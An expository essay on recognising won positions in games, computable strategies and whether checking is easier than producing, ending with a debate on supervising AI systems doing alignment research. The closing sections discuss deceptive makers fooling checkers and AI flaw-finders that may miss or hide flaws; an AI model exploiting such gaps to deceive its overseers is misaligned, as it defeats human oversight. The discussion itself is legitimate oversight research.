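Tokens never return to a Nim heap, but a chess piece can go back to where it came from. One of Fraenkel's small diagrams shows how such reversals can keep a player from winning a won position. From A, a player can move a token to a dead end or to B, and from B it can only go back to A. Whoever makes the last move wins. The player to move at A can win immediately by choosing the dead end. If she chooses B, her opponent has to return the token to A, and she can still win. Since both moves keep the position won for her, a player who only checks for that may choose B every time and never win.

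She also needs a measure of progress. In chess, some endgame tables provide one. Endgame tables are databases of positions with few pieces, computed by working backwards from the end of the game. They cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Some give only the result (win, draw or loss). With a king and queen against a lone king, many queen moves keep the win, so a player who relied on such a table could move the queen back and forth indefinitely. The opponent could then claim a draw once each side had made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Other tables give the number of moves to checkmate. A player who lowers that number with every move wins this ending in at most ten moves.

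In Connect Four, a player in a won position can force a win knowing only whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. Players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high. Each disc stays where it lands, so no position can recur, and a player who keeps moving to won positions eventually wins. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions, and in 2025 Markus Böck produced a table for looking up the result of each. The first player can force a win by looking up at most seven positions before each move and choosing a won one.

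Backward induction can supply the missing measure. One labels the positions that win in one move, then those that win in two, and so on, recording the round in which each is labelled. The winner then always moves towards positions labelled in earlier rounds. Fraenkel uses a more general version of this, called a counter function. Alternatively, in chess, one can treat the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move as part of the position. Positions then never repeat, so one-move look-ahead works again. But to recognise a won position, the player then has to know whether there is still time to win, which requires some information about distance.

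Zermelo was interested in much the same problem. According to Schwalbe and Walker, he cared more about how long a win can take than about who wins. He claimed that a player in a won position never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. If a position came up twice, he argued, the winning player could have played the first time as he did the second, and so won sooner. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig pointed out that this argument works only if the opponent also plays the same way each time, which he doesn't have to do.

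László Kalmár closed the gap soon afterwards by defining the won positions more carefully. He defined them as the smallest set that contains every finished win, every position from which the winner can move into the set, and every position from which all the opponent's moves lead into it. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, two positions that lead only to each other could be labelled a win and a loss for the player to move without breaking either rule of backward induction, even though play between them never ends. The smallest set excludes such pairs because it includes a position only if it leads towards an actual win. Kalmár proved that a player who can win at all can do so without repeating a position. Chess has very roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, so Zermelo's limit is no practical help there.

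### How hard is it to recognise a won position?

Recognising checkmate is easy even on an enormous board. It requires confirming that the king is under attack and that every possible move leaves it under attack. On an *n* × *n* board, the number of moves and the work needed to examine each one grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*, so the whole test takes polynomial time. Recognising a won position, by contrast, requires accounting for everything that could happen before checkmate.

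Two more classes of problems help describe how hard this can be. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXPTIME contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time (at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in *n*). Every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in EXPTIME.

The guest-list game, extended to any number of guests and conditions, is in PSPACE because a program can try one sequence of choices, note the result, erase the details and reuse the memory for the next. This may take exponential time, but at any moment the program stores only one line of play and a few notes. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in PSPACE. As far as anyone knows, the claim that the host can win has no short certificate,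 though a strong player may have other ways of convincing a weak one.

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or from PSPACE. But P does differ from EXPTIME, and the proof adds a time limit to the argument about the halting problem. A program D can take the text of any program, run that program on its own text for 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the length of the text, and then give the opposite answer. Any polynomial-time program finishes within 2ⁿ steps if its text is long enough, and adding instructions that do nothing can make any text long enough. So every polynomial-time program gives a different answer from D on at least one text, which means that none of them can solve the problem that D solves.

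Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can win from an arbitrary position in *n* × *n* chess is EXPTIME-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Recognising a won position in generalised chess is therefore provably harder than recognising checkmate, whereas the gap between checking a finished puzzle and finding a solution still depends on whether P equals NP.

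The theorem depends on leaving out the fifty-move rule. A rule of that kind limits the number of moves between captures or pawn moves, and a game can contain only so many of those. A game then lasts at most a polynomial number of moves, which puts the problem in PSPACE, and the gap is again a conjecture.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board. In a note in the online mathematics magazine Plus (*Editorial*, 2006), Fraenkel rejects the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. Nim with 140 heaps of up to 140 tokens has more positions than the usual estimates for chess, yet a computer can find the right move in a few seconds. He thinks the important differences are that chess positions can repeat, that pieces capture each other, and that a chess position rarely splits into independent parts as Nim splits into heaps. He accepts that 8 ×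 8 chess might have an easy perfect strategy that somehow depends on the number 8. In an expanded version of the note, Fraenkel (2006) calls an easy strategy for chess rather unlikely. That seems reasonable, but it is his judgement and doesn't follow from the theorem.

### A won position without a strategy

Sometimes we can prove that a position is won without finding out how to win it. Hex is a two-player game on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty cell. Black tries to connect one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect the other pair. Stones never move, and on a full board exactly one player has connected their sides, so there are no draws. In the 1940s John Nash showed that the first player can force a win on any board with equal sides.

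In Hex, the first player has a winning strategy. One of the players must have one, because the game is finite and cannot end in a draw. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if she were second. If the strategy required the cell where her extra stone already was, she could place a stone on any other empty cell and treat that as the extra one. An extra stone never harms its owner, so she would win. But both players cannot win the same game, so the second player has no winning strategy.

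This is a strategy-stealing argument, but it doesn't give the first player a winning strategy or even a first move. Looking one move ahead doesn't help either, because she would have to recognise every won position, and the argument identifies only the empty board. On an 11 × 11 board, she has 121 possible first moves and would need to know which of the resulting positions she could still win.

If the board is one cell longer in one direction than in the other, the player with the shorter distance to cover has an explicit method for winning, even if she moves second. She divides the cells into suitable pairs, and whenever the opponent takes one cell of a pair, she takes the other.

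For boards with equal sides, people and computers have had to find strategies one size at a time. Pawlewicz and Hayward report in *solving 10x10 hex* that Jing Yang solved 17 of the 49 possible first moves on the 7 × 7 board in 2001, and openings on the 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 boards in the next two years. Computers have since identified every winning first move on boards up to 9 × 9, and four on the 10 × 10 board. Demer and Selinger (2025) say in *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* that explicit winning strategies exist only for very small boards. They describe one for 11 × 11, but it relies on a handicap that gives one side a starting advantage.

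Zermelo expected that chess would no longer really be a game if anyone settled who wins from the starting position. Hex has survived even though the first player is known to have a winning strategy, partly because knowing that is little use without knowing the strategy. The first player still has a large advantage in practice, so serious players use a swap rule, which lets the second player change sides after the first stone. In theory the second player can then always win, because one side must have a winning position and she can choose that side. To choose correctly, she has to recognise whether the first stone gives the side that played it a winning position.

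Recognising won positions in Hex is PSPACE-complete. A game on an *n* × *n* board lasts at most *n*² moves, so a perfect player could find the winner of any position by playing both sides to the end. Choosing perfect moves must therefore be hard too, unless P equals PSPACE. Demer and Selinger compare Hex with Bridg-It, in which players draw lines between dots to connect opposite sides of a board. An efficient algorithm finds the winner of any Bridg-It position. When they redraw both games as networks, each available move touches at most two connections in Bridg-It and at most three in Hex. Raising the limit from two to three is enough to make finding the winner PSPACE-complete, and it remains PSPACE-complete when four or more are allowed.

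In some games, a winning strategy is hard to find even when there is a proof that the first player can win. Greg Bodwin and Ofer Grossman proved in 2019 that in two families of games to which strategy stealing applies, finding the winning strategy is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### What it means to solve a game

People who study games distinguish three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution establishes who wins from the starting position, or that the game is a draw, but need not include a strategy. A weak solution includes a practical method for getting that result from the start against any opposition. A strong solution does this for every legal position. Hex has an ultra-weak solution on every board with equal sides, and Connect Four has a strong solution.

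Checkers (draughts in Britain) is weakly solved. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team announced a proof that each player can guarantee a draw from the starting position on the standard 8 × 8 board. The work took 18 years and used as many as 200 desktop computers at once. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof needed only about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million positions.

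The proof could leave out most positions because a player who wants to guarantee a draw needs only one good move at each turn. The proof has to cover every reply by her opponent, but not the positions her other moves would lead to. Someone who follows the solution from the start will never lose. But if she joins a game halfway through, she may be in a position the solution does not cover, and then she cannot look up whether she can win.

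## Can a win be easy to check and beyond the reach of every machine?

With enough time and memory, a computer can solve any finite game, as one did with checkers. In 1957 Michael Rabin described a three-move game in which a computer can check who has won. One of the players has a winning strategy, but no program can play that strategy, no matter how much time and memory it has.

### Rabin's game

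Suppes (1958) set out the game in a review of Rabin's paper. Player I names a whole number *i* (0, 1, 2 and so on). Player II hears it and names a whole number *j*. Player I then names a third number, *k*. The rules specify a function *g* that a computer can calculate for any whole number. Player I wins if *g*(*k*) = *i* + *j*, and otherwise Player II wins.

Suppose first that *g*(*k*) = 2*k*. Player I can match any even total and no odd one, so Player II only has to make *i* + *j* odd. If he opens with 6, she can answer 1, and if he opens with 7, she can answer 0.

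For any *g*, Player II is safe if the total is outside G, the set of all values of *g*. Rabin chose a *g* for which she can always make the total fall outside G, but she cannot do so by following a program. To do this, he used a kind of set that Emil Post had discovered in 1944.

Post called a set of whole numbers simple if a program can list all its members, infinitely many numbers lie outside it, and any program that lists only numbers outside it lists finitely many of them.

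Post gave a procedure that a computer can use to list the members of such a set. The computer numbers all the programs that print whole numbers, starting from 0, and runs them side by side. When program *e* first prints a number greater than 2*e*, the computer puts that number in the set and ignores program *e* from then on. For instance, program 3 contributes the first number above 6 that it prints, if there is one.

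If a program prints infinitely many different numbers, one of them is large enough to go into the set, so the program can't print only outsiders. Yet there are infinitely many outsiders. Among the 201 numbers from 0 to 200, only programs 0 to 99 can contribute any, since program 100 and later programs contribute nothing below 201. At most 100 of these numbers are therefore in the set, which leaves at least 101 outside it. The same count works for larger ranges, and the number left outside grows with the range.

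Now let *g*(0) be the first number to enter the set, *g*(1) the second, and so on, so that G is simple. Player II has a winning strategy, because for every *i* some number *t* greater than *i* lies outside G. She names *j* = *t* − *i*. The total is then *t*, so no *k* can win for her opponent.

Suppose a program could calculate a winning reply *f*(*i*) for Player II to every *i*. Another program could then print *i* + *f*(*i*) for *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every number it printed would lie outside G, since otherwise Player I could win. The numbers would grow without limit, because *i* + *f*(*i*) is at least *i*. The program would therefore list infinitely many numbers outside G and none inside it, which is impossible when G is simple. So Player II has a winning strategy, but not a computable one (one that a program can follow).

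Checking a finished play takes one calculation of *g* and one addition. But Player II cannot recognise a won position. She would have to know that her total will never appear in an endless list, and this criterion is not even confirmable. If it were, she could test all the possible totals side by side and use the first one that passed. Player I has an easier task on his last move. If the total is in G, he can find it by calculating *g*(0), *g*(1), *g*(2) and so on, which is McCarthy's generate and test. The search runs forever only if the total is not in G, in which case he has already lost.

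### One case and all cases

Rabin's theorem rules out a single program that replies correctly to every *i*. For any particular *i*, a program that just prints a right reply is enough. A long enough table could hold a right reply to every *i* up to a billion, so if the rules limited the size of the numbers, some program would play perfectly.

A table can exist without anyone being able to write it. Given any fixed list of axioms that prove only true statements about G, a program can go through all the proofs from them and print each number shown to be outside G. Because G is simple, the program prints only finitely many numbers. So once *i* is larger than every printed number, Player II cannot prove from these axioms that any reply wins, although infinitely many do. Stronger axioms may add more numbers, but only finitely many.

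The theorem also only rules out a program that wins every game. If we replace 2*e* with 1,000*e* in Post's construction, the set is still simple, but it contains at most about one number in a thousand. Player II can then choose *j* at random from a large enough range and win more than 99% of her games, whatever Player I says first, which is good enough for most practical purposes.

*Undecidable problems* (2012), a survey of questions that no algorithm can answer, describes a game with a single move. The rules contain a computer program, and the only player to move names a positive number and wins if the program stops within that many steps. If the program ever stops, any sufficiently large number wins, so her whole strategy is one number that a trivial machine could print. But no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether she can win, since that would solve the halting problem. In Rabin's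 game, by contrast, we know which player can win, but no machine can supply a winning method.

Rabin also considered repeated play between the same two people. Suppes reports that if Player II always uses the same computable strategy, Player I can discover how to beat it after a finite number of games. He can open the first game with 0, the next with 1, the next with 2 and so on, recording the total each time. After each game he calculates a few more values of *g*. Since no program replies correctly to every *i*, one of the recorded totals must eventually appear among those values. From then on he repeats the *i* that led to it, gets the same *j*, and names the winning *k*. He doesn't need to see her program, but he can't say in advance how many games he will lose first.

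### Games with ordinary equations

Post's set depends on a list of all programs, which makes the win condition look contrived. The mathematician J. P. Jones obtained the same result with school algebra. In his games, two players take turns choosing whole numbers as values for the variables of a polynomial with integer coefficients. The player with the last move wins if the polynomial equals 0, which anyone can check by adding and multiplying.

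Sadovnikov gives a small example in a course paper, with players called Alexander and Xerxes. Without the moves that have no effect, the equation is

(*x* + *a*)² + 1 = (*y* + 2)(*z* + 2).

Xerxes names *x*, Alexander names *a*, and Xerxes then names *y* and *z*. Xerxes wins if the two sides of the equation are equal. The right-hand side is always a product of two numbers greater than 1, so Alexander wants the left-hand side to be prime. If Xerxes names 11, Alexander can win by naming 3, because 14² + 1 = 197 is prime. If Alexander names 1 instead, Xerxes can win, because 12² + 1 = 145 = 5 × 29.

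If there are infinitely many primes of the form *n*² + 1, Alexander can always reach one by making *a* large enough, so he has a winning strategy. If there are only finitely many, Xerxes wins by starting beyond the last of them. Nobody knew which was true when Sadovnikov wrote, so nobody knew who could win, but whoever has a winning strategy has a computable one. Alexander would try values of *a* until he found a prime, and Xerxes would need only one sufficiently large number.

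In 1982 Jones published an explicit equation for which Xerxes has a winning strategy but no computable one. Such equations exist because of the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. It shows that for any confirmable property of whole numbers, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the number has the property. We can therefore write "this total is in G" as an equation, and a player can prove the statement by naming numbers that solve it.

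The games can be short. In *Computational complexity of winning strategies in two player polynomial games*, Jones (1991) recalls his proof that a six-move game may have no computable winning strategy for either player. He adds that a four-move game may have no winning strategy that runs in polynomial time. With two moves, deciding whether the first player can win is NP-complete.

It also matters whether the player trying to win moves first or has to reply. Sadovnikov describes a game in which Alexander wins if his first number lies outside a certain set, and no algorithm can decide which numbers do. Alexander moves first, so if he happens to find one such number, he can use it in every game. Xerxes can't do this in Jones's game, because he needs replies to infinitely many different moves.

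### How far beyond a machine the strategies can be

Player II could win Rabin's game with a computer and a hypothetical box that correctly answers whether any ordinary program stops. For each total above *i*, Player II could ask the box whether a search for that total among the values of *g* would ever stop, and use the first total for which the answer was no.

No program that uses the box can decide, for every program that uses the box, whether it will stop, for the same reason that no ordinary program can solve the halting problem. A second box could answer those questions, but programs that used the second box would need a third. Another box could combine all the boxes with finite numbers, and the series could continue from there through any infinite level that a computer program can describe. A set is called hyperarithmetical if a program can decide it with the help of some box in this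 series.

In *Complexity of winning strategies*, Blass (1972) asked how many levels a player might need. In his games, the players can keep naming numbers for ever, but every play is decided after finitely many moves, and a program can tell when. He proved that one of the players always has a hyperarithmetical winning strategy. In the proof, he labels each position with the player who can win from it. That player then chooses the smallest number that leads to a position with the same label. The player again looks only one move ahead, so the extra levels are needed only to work out the labels.

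He also proved that no level in the series is enough for every game. For any hyperarithmetical set A, Blass described a game in which the first player names a number *n* and the second player must say whether *n* is in A. Each player then lists members of an ordered collection, each lower than the last, and the first to break the rules of the list loses. In some collections the list can go on for ever, as with the fractions ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, but in others it cannot, as with the whole numbers, where it must stop at 0 or earlier. Blass chose the collections so that if the second player answers correctly, she can continue for ever and her opponent cannot. If she answers wrongly, her opponent can continue for ever and she cannot.

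Every winning strategy for the second player must therefore answer correctly about every *n*. Anyone with such a strategy could find out whether *n* is in A by naming *n* and reading the first reply. So the strategy is at least as hard to compute as A, even though one can check a loss by comparing two numbers or testing whether a number belongs to a collection.

Blass shows that even the hyperarithmetical limit fails if the first player's win condition is only confirmable. In his example, the second player can always win by continuing a descending list for ever, but none of her winning strategies is hyperarithmetical.

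### Chess on a board without edges

Infinite chess has the usual pieces on a board that extends for ever in every direction. There is no standard starting position, so the players choose one. Pawns never promote, and a game that never ends is a draw. A queen may have infinitely many legal moves, so even a search two moves deep might never finish.

Nevertheless, *The mate-in-n problem of infinite chess is decidable* (Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht, 2012) proved that an algorithm can decide whether a player can force mate within any given number of moves from a position with finitely many pieces. The algorithm doesn't try the moves one at a time. For mate in one, infinitely many moves can be treated as one, because a rook that gives checkmate from very far away also does so from any greater distance along the same line.

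For longer mates, the proof uses the facts that no new pieces appear during the game and that the long-range pieces move in straight lines, which one can describe using only addition. "White can force mate in *n* moves" can therefore be written as a statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Mathematicians have known since 1929 that an algorithm can decide whether any statement of that kind is true, even one with many alternations of "there is" and "for every". The proof also gives a computable strategy for winning as quickly as possible.

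In infinite chess, a player can be certain to win without any limit on how long it will take. *Transfinite Game Values in Infinite Chess* (Evans and Hamkins, 2013) gives an example in which Black's best move is to send a rook as far up the board as he likes. White then drives the black king up towards the rook and mates it when it has nowhere left to go. If the rook stops on the tenth row, this takes five moves, and Black can make it take longer by moving the rook further. White has a forced win, but the position isn't mate in *n* for any *n*, so testing for mate in one, then mate in two, and so on would go on for ever without finding the win.

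A table of wins and draws doesn't show whether White is making progress towards a win. Evans and Hamkins measure White's distance from victory with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The position with the rook has the value ω, the first infinite ordinal, because each of Black's moves leaves a finite number of moves to mate, and he can make that number as large as he wants. At ω·2, he makes such a choice twice. White wins by lowering the value with every move, which always works because a descending sequence of ordinals has to stop, however high it starts.

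In 2012, Brumleve and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can recognise all the won positions with finitely many pieces, and even whether the set of such positions is hyperarithmetical.

More is known about boards with infinitely many pieces. Nobody could set up such a position, but it counts as computable if a program can tell which piece, if any, stands on any given square. *Universality of Infinite Chess* (Bolan and Tsevas, February 2026) shows how to turn a very wide class of games, including those Blass studied, into chess positions. In these positions, both kings are trapped and each side has one free bishop at a time. The bishops chase each other through a branching network of empty diagonals, and a player names a number by choosing where to leave a diagonal. Whoever reaches a place with no way out loses.

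Together with Blass's theorem, this means that for every hyperarithmetical set there is a computable chess position for which any winning strategy can be used to compute the set. Each position has a finite description, and a won game ends in an ordinary checkmate. The construction does not answer the separate question about positions with finitely many pieces.

Some infinite positions also make it unclear what "being able to win" should mean. Evans and Hamkins describe a computable position in which White has a program that beats every program Black could use, but Black can force a draw if he doesn't have to follow a program. Black is like someone in a maze that has an endless route, but where any program for choosing turns eventually leads to a dead end. Bolan and Tsevas found a position in which White's program beats even every hyperarithmetical strategy, although Black can still draw in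 principle.

By the definition used so far, White cannot force a win in either position, because a winning strategy must beat every possible reply. But if both players are machines, White will win every time. So whether White is able to win depends on which opponents we count as possible.

### Winning without making a choice

In the games so far, the hard part was finding good moves or knowing who could find them. In *Magic: The Gathering*, a trading card game about magical combat, predicting the winner can be impossible even when neither player has any choices left.

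*Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how to build any Turing machine within a game of Magic. Both players use tournament-legal decks, and the construction doesn't rely on chance or hidden cards. Once it is in place, the rules force every move by both players, and these moves carry out the machine's calculation. The first player wins if and only if the machine stops. No algorithm can always predict the result, because it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

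The first player needs no skill to win a game like this, because she only has to do what the rules require. If the machine stops, she will win and everyone will see it. If it never stops, the players can go on for as long as they like without finding that out.

A later paper, *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), uses "end game" to mean a game in which neither player has any unforced moves left. Even recognising an end game may be hard. Some positions seem to offer infinitely many different moves, and the paper conjectures that no algorithm can always tell whether a player has any legal move.

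## Can it be easier to produce a success than to check one?

In Rabin's game and on the infinite chessboard, winning was hard and checking a finished play was easy. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), gives an example of the reverse in a blog post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that stops, since one instruction to print "hello" is enough. But checking whether a program stops is impossible in general, because no algorithm can decide this for every program (the halting problem).

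Wentworth thinks people expect checking to be easier because they have P and NP in mind. "Yes" answers to NP problems are easy to check by definition, so anyone who takes examples from NP has selected for easy checks. He says the general rule then reduces to "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Even this narrower claim assumes that P ≠ NP.

The example shows that checking is not always easier than producing, if checking means deciding whether any given program stops. This is impossible only because of the programs that never stop, since we can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does.

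The opposite criterion, that a program never stops, gives a stronger example. Such a program is easy to write, because it needs only an instruction that jumps back to itself. But the criterion is not confirmable, so a checker may be unable to confirm a success, however long she works.

### Multiplying two primes

Both examples allow the checker unlimited time. One of the post's commenters suggested a case that matters when the checker has a deadline. The task is to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes. 8,633 qualifies because it is 89 × 97, but 9,367 doesn't because it is 17 × 19 × 29. The maker picks two primes and multiplies them. A checker who receives only the number can quickly find out whether it is prime, but not how many primes it is made of. The commenter says the checker would have to factor it. That hasn't been proved, but nobody knows a quick way to avoid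 factoring.

Computers make such numbers all the time, because the encryption system RSA depends on them. As Valsorda explains in *Benchmarking RSA Key Generation*, a program makes a 2,048-bit key by generating random 1,024-bit numbers until it has two primes, then multiplying them. About one in 710 numbers of that length is prime, so this doesn't take long. Anyone who could factor the product quickly could break the encryption.

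Bach found a method for picking a random number from a large range together with its prime factors, so the maker isn't limited to numbers of a special kind. On a medium-sized computer of the day, the method took about two minutes for a 120-digit number.

The maker's advantage comes from random choices. If a quick routine with no randomness produced the successes, a checker who knew the routine could run it herself and see whether it produced the submission, as another commenter pointed out. But if the maker tosses a coin 100 times during the routine, it can run in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different ways, and the checker doesn't know how the maker's coins landed.

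Another example in the discussion uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. It is easy to hash a large prime, but very hard to tell whether a given string is the hash of a prime. The hashes must be long enough, because if they are short, there are so many primes that nearly every string is the hash of one, and a checker who always says yes will nearly always be right.

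These examples rest on unproved assumptions, unlike the halting example, which rests on a theorem. But they involve ordinary finite tasks where a typical success is hard to check.

### Asking for a clearer case

One commenter replied that Wentworth's example makes a rather mundane point. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, you can make one that is 12 inches tall. But if someone gives you a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" for a heap of sand to check it, so in practice you would ask them to make it taller.

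You can treat programs the same way. Someone could submit a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. Whether it stops is a deep question, but a person who just wanted a program that stops can ask for a different one without answering it.

This means the checker can accept clear successes and send everything else back, without having to decide every case. For programs, she could accept only those with no loops and no part that calls itself, since such programs always stop. This rule rejects many good programs, but a maker who only has to produce something that stops can easily comply. Websites do something similar, as another commenter observed. It is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless, so most sites refuse it from users and offer a simpler format instead.

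Asking for a clearer case works less well for products of two primes. A checker could insist on numbers like 2,878, which is easy to recognise because it is 2 × 1,439, but a number with such a small factor is useless for encryption. Encryption needs products that nobody but their maker can factor, so one that was clear enough to check easily would not be secure.

### Asking for a reason

Another commenter thought Wentworth had misunderstood what checking means in this context. In the theory of NP, the checker examines a proof of the answer, and Wentworth's maker had offered no proof that her program stops. If she supplies a proof that is too hard to follow, the checker can reject that too.

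Someone who makes a number by multiplying two primes can make it easy to check by supplying the factors. The checker then multiplies them and tests that both are prime. An RSA user has to keep the factors secret, but cryptographers have devised certificates that prove a number is a product of two primes without revealing either.

The number of steps a program takes may not be a good enough certificate that it stops. If the program counts down from 10¹⁰⁰, nobody can run it to the end. But a short argument shows that it will stop, because the number falls by 1 each time and the program ends at zero.

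Someone who knows she has succeeded must have grounds for thinking so, and she can usually pass them on. A further commenter noted that the grounds may be a proof or just a record of how she made the thing. So none of the examples shows that makers have trouble checking their own work. Someone who multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633 doesn't have to factor it. But people can also succeed without knowing it. A programmer who keeps changing her program until it seems to work may have written one that always stops, and be unable to say why.

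A more technical reply compares finding and checking a proof of the answer to a fixed type of yes-or-no question. If the checker may choose what counts as a proof, checking can't be harder than finding, because she can accept an empty proof and work out the answer with the finder's method. This reasoning, which also shows that P is inside NP, is correct, but it concerns questions that somebody else has set. Wentworth's maker chooses her own question, and it is much easier to think of a number whose factors you already know than to factor one that somebody else has picked.

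### One program or all programs

The halting example also compares unequal tasks, because the maker needs only one program that stops, while the checker needs a method that works for every program. One commenter said that a fair comparison would require the maker to generate all the programs that stop, which is also impossible.

A computer can run all programs side by side and print each one when it stops, much as in Post's construction, so every program that stops will eventually appear. But no computer can print all the programs that stop in order of length. If it could, we could decide whether a program stops by waiting for a longer one to appear and checking whether the first had been left out.

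Still, the commenter is right that the two tasks should have the same scope, and the maker's advantage shrinks when they do. Anyone who can write a complete, finite list of successes can check someone else's list against their own. And if the maker and the checker both deal with a single program, the theorem no longer applies.

The product of two large primes is still an example despite this objection. One person makes a single number, and as far as anyone knows, a checker given only that number has no practical way to confirm that it is the product of two primes.

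### When the maker wants to deceive the checker

Wentworth's side answered that a checker may have to be ready for every possible submission, because somebody is choosing submissions to defeat her. Asking for a clearer case is then less reassuring, because a dishonest maker will look for a pile that only seems to be 12 inches tall rather than offer one of 6.0000001 inches.

The program D in the proof about the halting problem is a submission of this kind, since it does the opposite of what the supposed checker H predicts. But this works only because H has to answer yes or no. If H may also answer "not sure", it can give that answer for D without making a mistake. The rule against loops is also safe against any maker, because no program that obeys it runs forever. So a deceiver can't get a bad program past a checker who accepts only what a sound rule guarantees, though he may waste her time.

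People are seldom that strict. A reviewer who is unsure about a piece of code can ask for a simpler version, so her uncertainty does little harm. The danger is that she feels sure and is wrong, and a deceiver will look for submissions that make her confident in a wrong judgement.

How much this matters depends on how many mistakes are acceptable. The commenter with the sand pile had given everyday examples of checking being easier. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. One reply was that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. If missing a mistake carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. The response was that nobody would be competent to write one by that standard either. For fraud, a reasonable chance of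 detection may be enough.

### Confirming a flaw and confirming that there is none

Computer security is a difficult case for people who think checking is easy. Someone hiding a weakness in a program can put all their effort into one place, while the checker has to look everywhere. Both sides of the debate accepted that writing secure software is easier than confirming that any given piece of software is secure.

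However, a weakness is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. If their explanation isn't convincing, they can demonstrate the weakness by attacking the program. So a checker with a good assistant may only have to judge the assistant's claims.

A commenter who took this view asked for a counterexample, a weakness that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. In the Underhanded C competition, programmers write innocent-looking code that does something harmful. The commenter had looked at some of the results and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with help.

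The reply was that people would rarely notice such counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. A second, indirect argument for the same side was that jury verdicts are notoriously unreliable, even though each lawyer can point out the flaws in the other's case.

None of this evidence is very strong. Juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as ignoring or misunderstanding the official criteria. Entrants also have to impress the judges, so they presumably prefer tricks that are easy to explain. A better test, also suggested in the discussion, is to look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred.

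Even if every flaw is easy to confirm, the absence of flaws may not be. A single input that makes a program go wrong proves that the program has a flaw, but to prove that it has none, you have to show that every input works. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test.

In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Luu disputes the common conclusion that informal reasoning is therefore more important than testing. Someone who only reasons informally about a program can also miss a flaw.

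Another commenter raised this problem about assistants. The assistant names a flaw, we fix it, and we ask again. Eventually it reports no more flaws, and we still have to decide whether any are left. The answer depends on how likely the assistant was to find and report a remaining flaw.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) describes measuring this by deliberately adding a flaw to a piece of work and seeing whether the checkers find it. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing one flaw, and the assistant finds 95% of planted flaws. If the assistant reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5%. But this assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, and Leike accepts that planting realistic flaws could be difficult. A flaw that somebody has tried to hide is likely to be harder to find than a planted one.

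A mathematical proof can do better than testing because it can cover every input at once, but it only rules out the kinds of flaw that someone has defined in advance. So there is a good case that people can confirm a flaw once they know where to look, but that isn't enough for them to know when they can stop looking.

### Handing work over to AI systems

The dispute matters to the people involved because it affects whether humans can safely delegate work, including alignment research, to AI systems. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team to delegate alignment research in this way, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), the team planned to work out how to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research as well as a human, and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years.

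The plan requires people to tell good research from bad. Leike had argued a few months earlier that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Spectators can see who is winning a match without being able to play well, and buyers can choose between smartphones that they could not build. When his audience raised exceptions, he accepted some from cryptography, such as that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. But he claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

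He proposed that one AI system should point out possible flaws in another's work, and that people should check whether the flaws are real. The resulting research would be free of any flaws that people could recognise once they were pointed out. He acknowledged that the system looking for flaws might miss some, and that it is hard to know when to trust it.

A critic in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that choosing research because it looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This can happen without anyone meaning to deceive. If 1,000 proposals include one that is sound and ten that are unsound but convincing, a reviewer who keeps whatever convinces her will keep eleven, ten of them unsound. Another participant answered that it was very unclear how big a problem this would be for alignment research.

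Wentworth (*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, 2024) doubts that people are good enough at checking to delegate this kind of work. If he looked closely at a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator, he would expect to find it worse than it should be in ways he had never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He couldn't even write a test for which refrigerator is best for him, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough.

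He sees a similar problem with hiring a contractor to write software. Formal verification can in principle prove that the code does what he wants, but stating exactly what he wants can take as much work as writing the code.

Wentworth describes this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano thinks checking is generally easy. One commenter disputed this, saying Christiano thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

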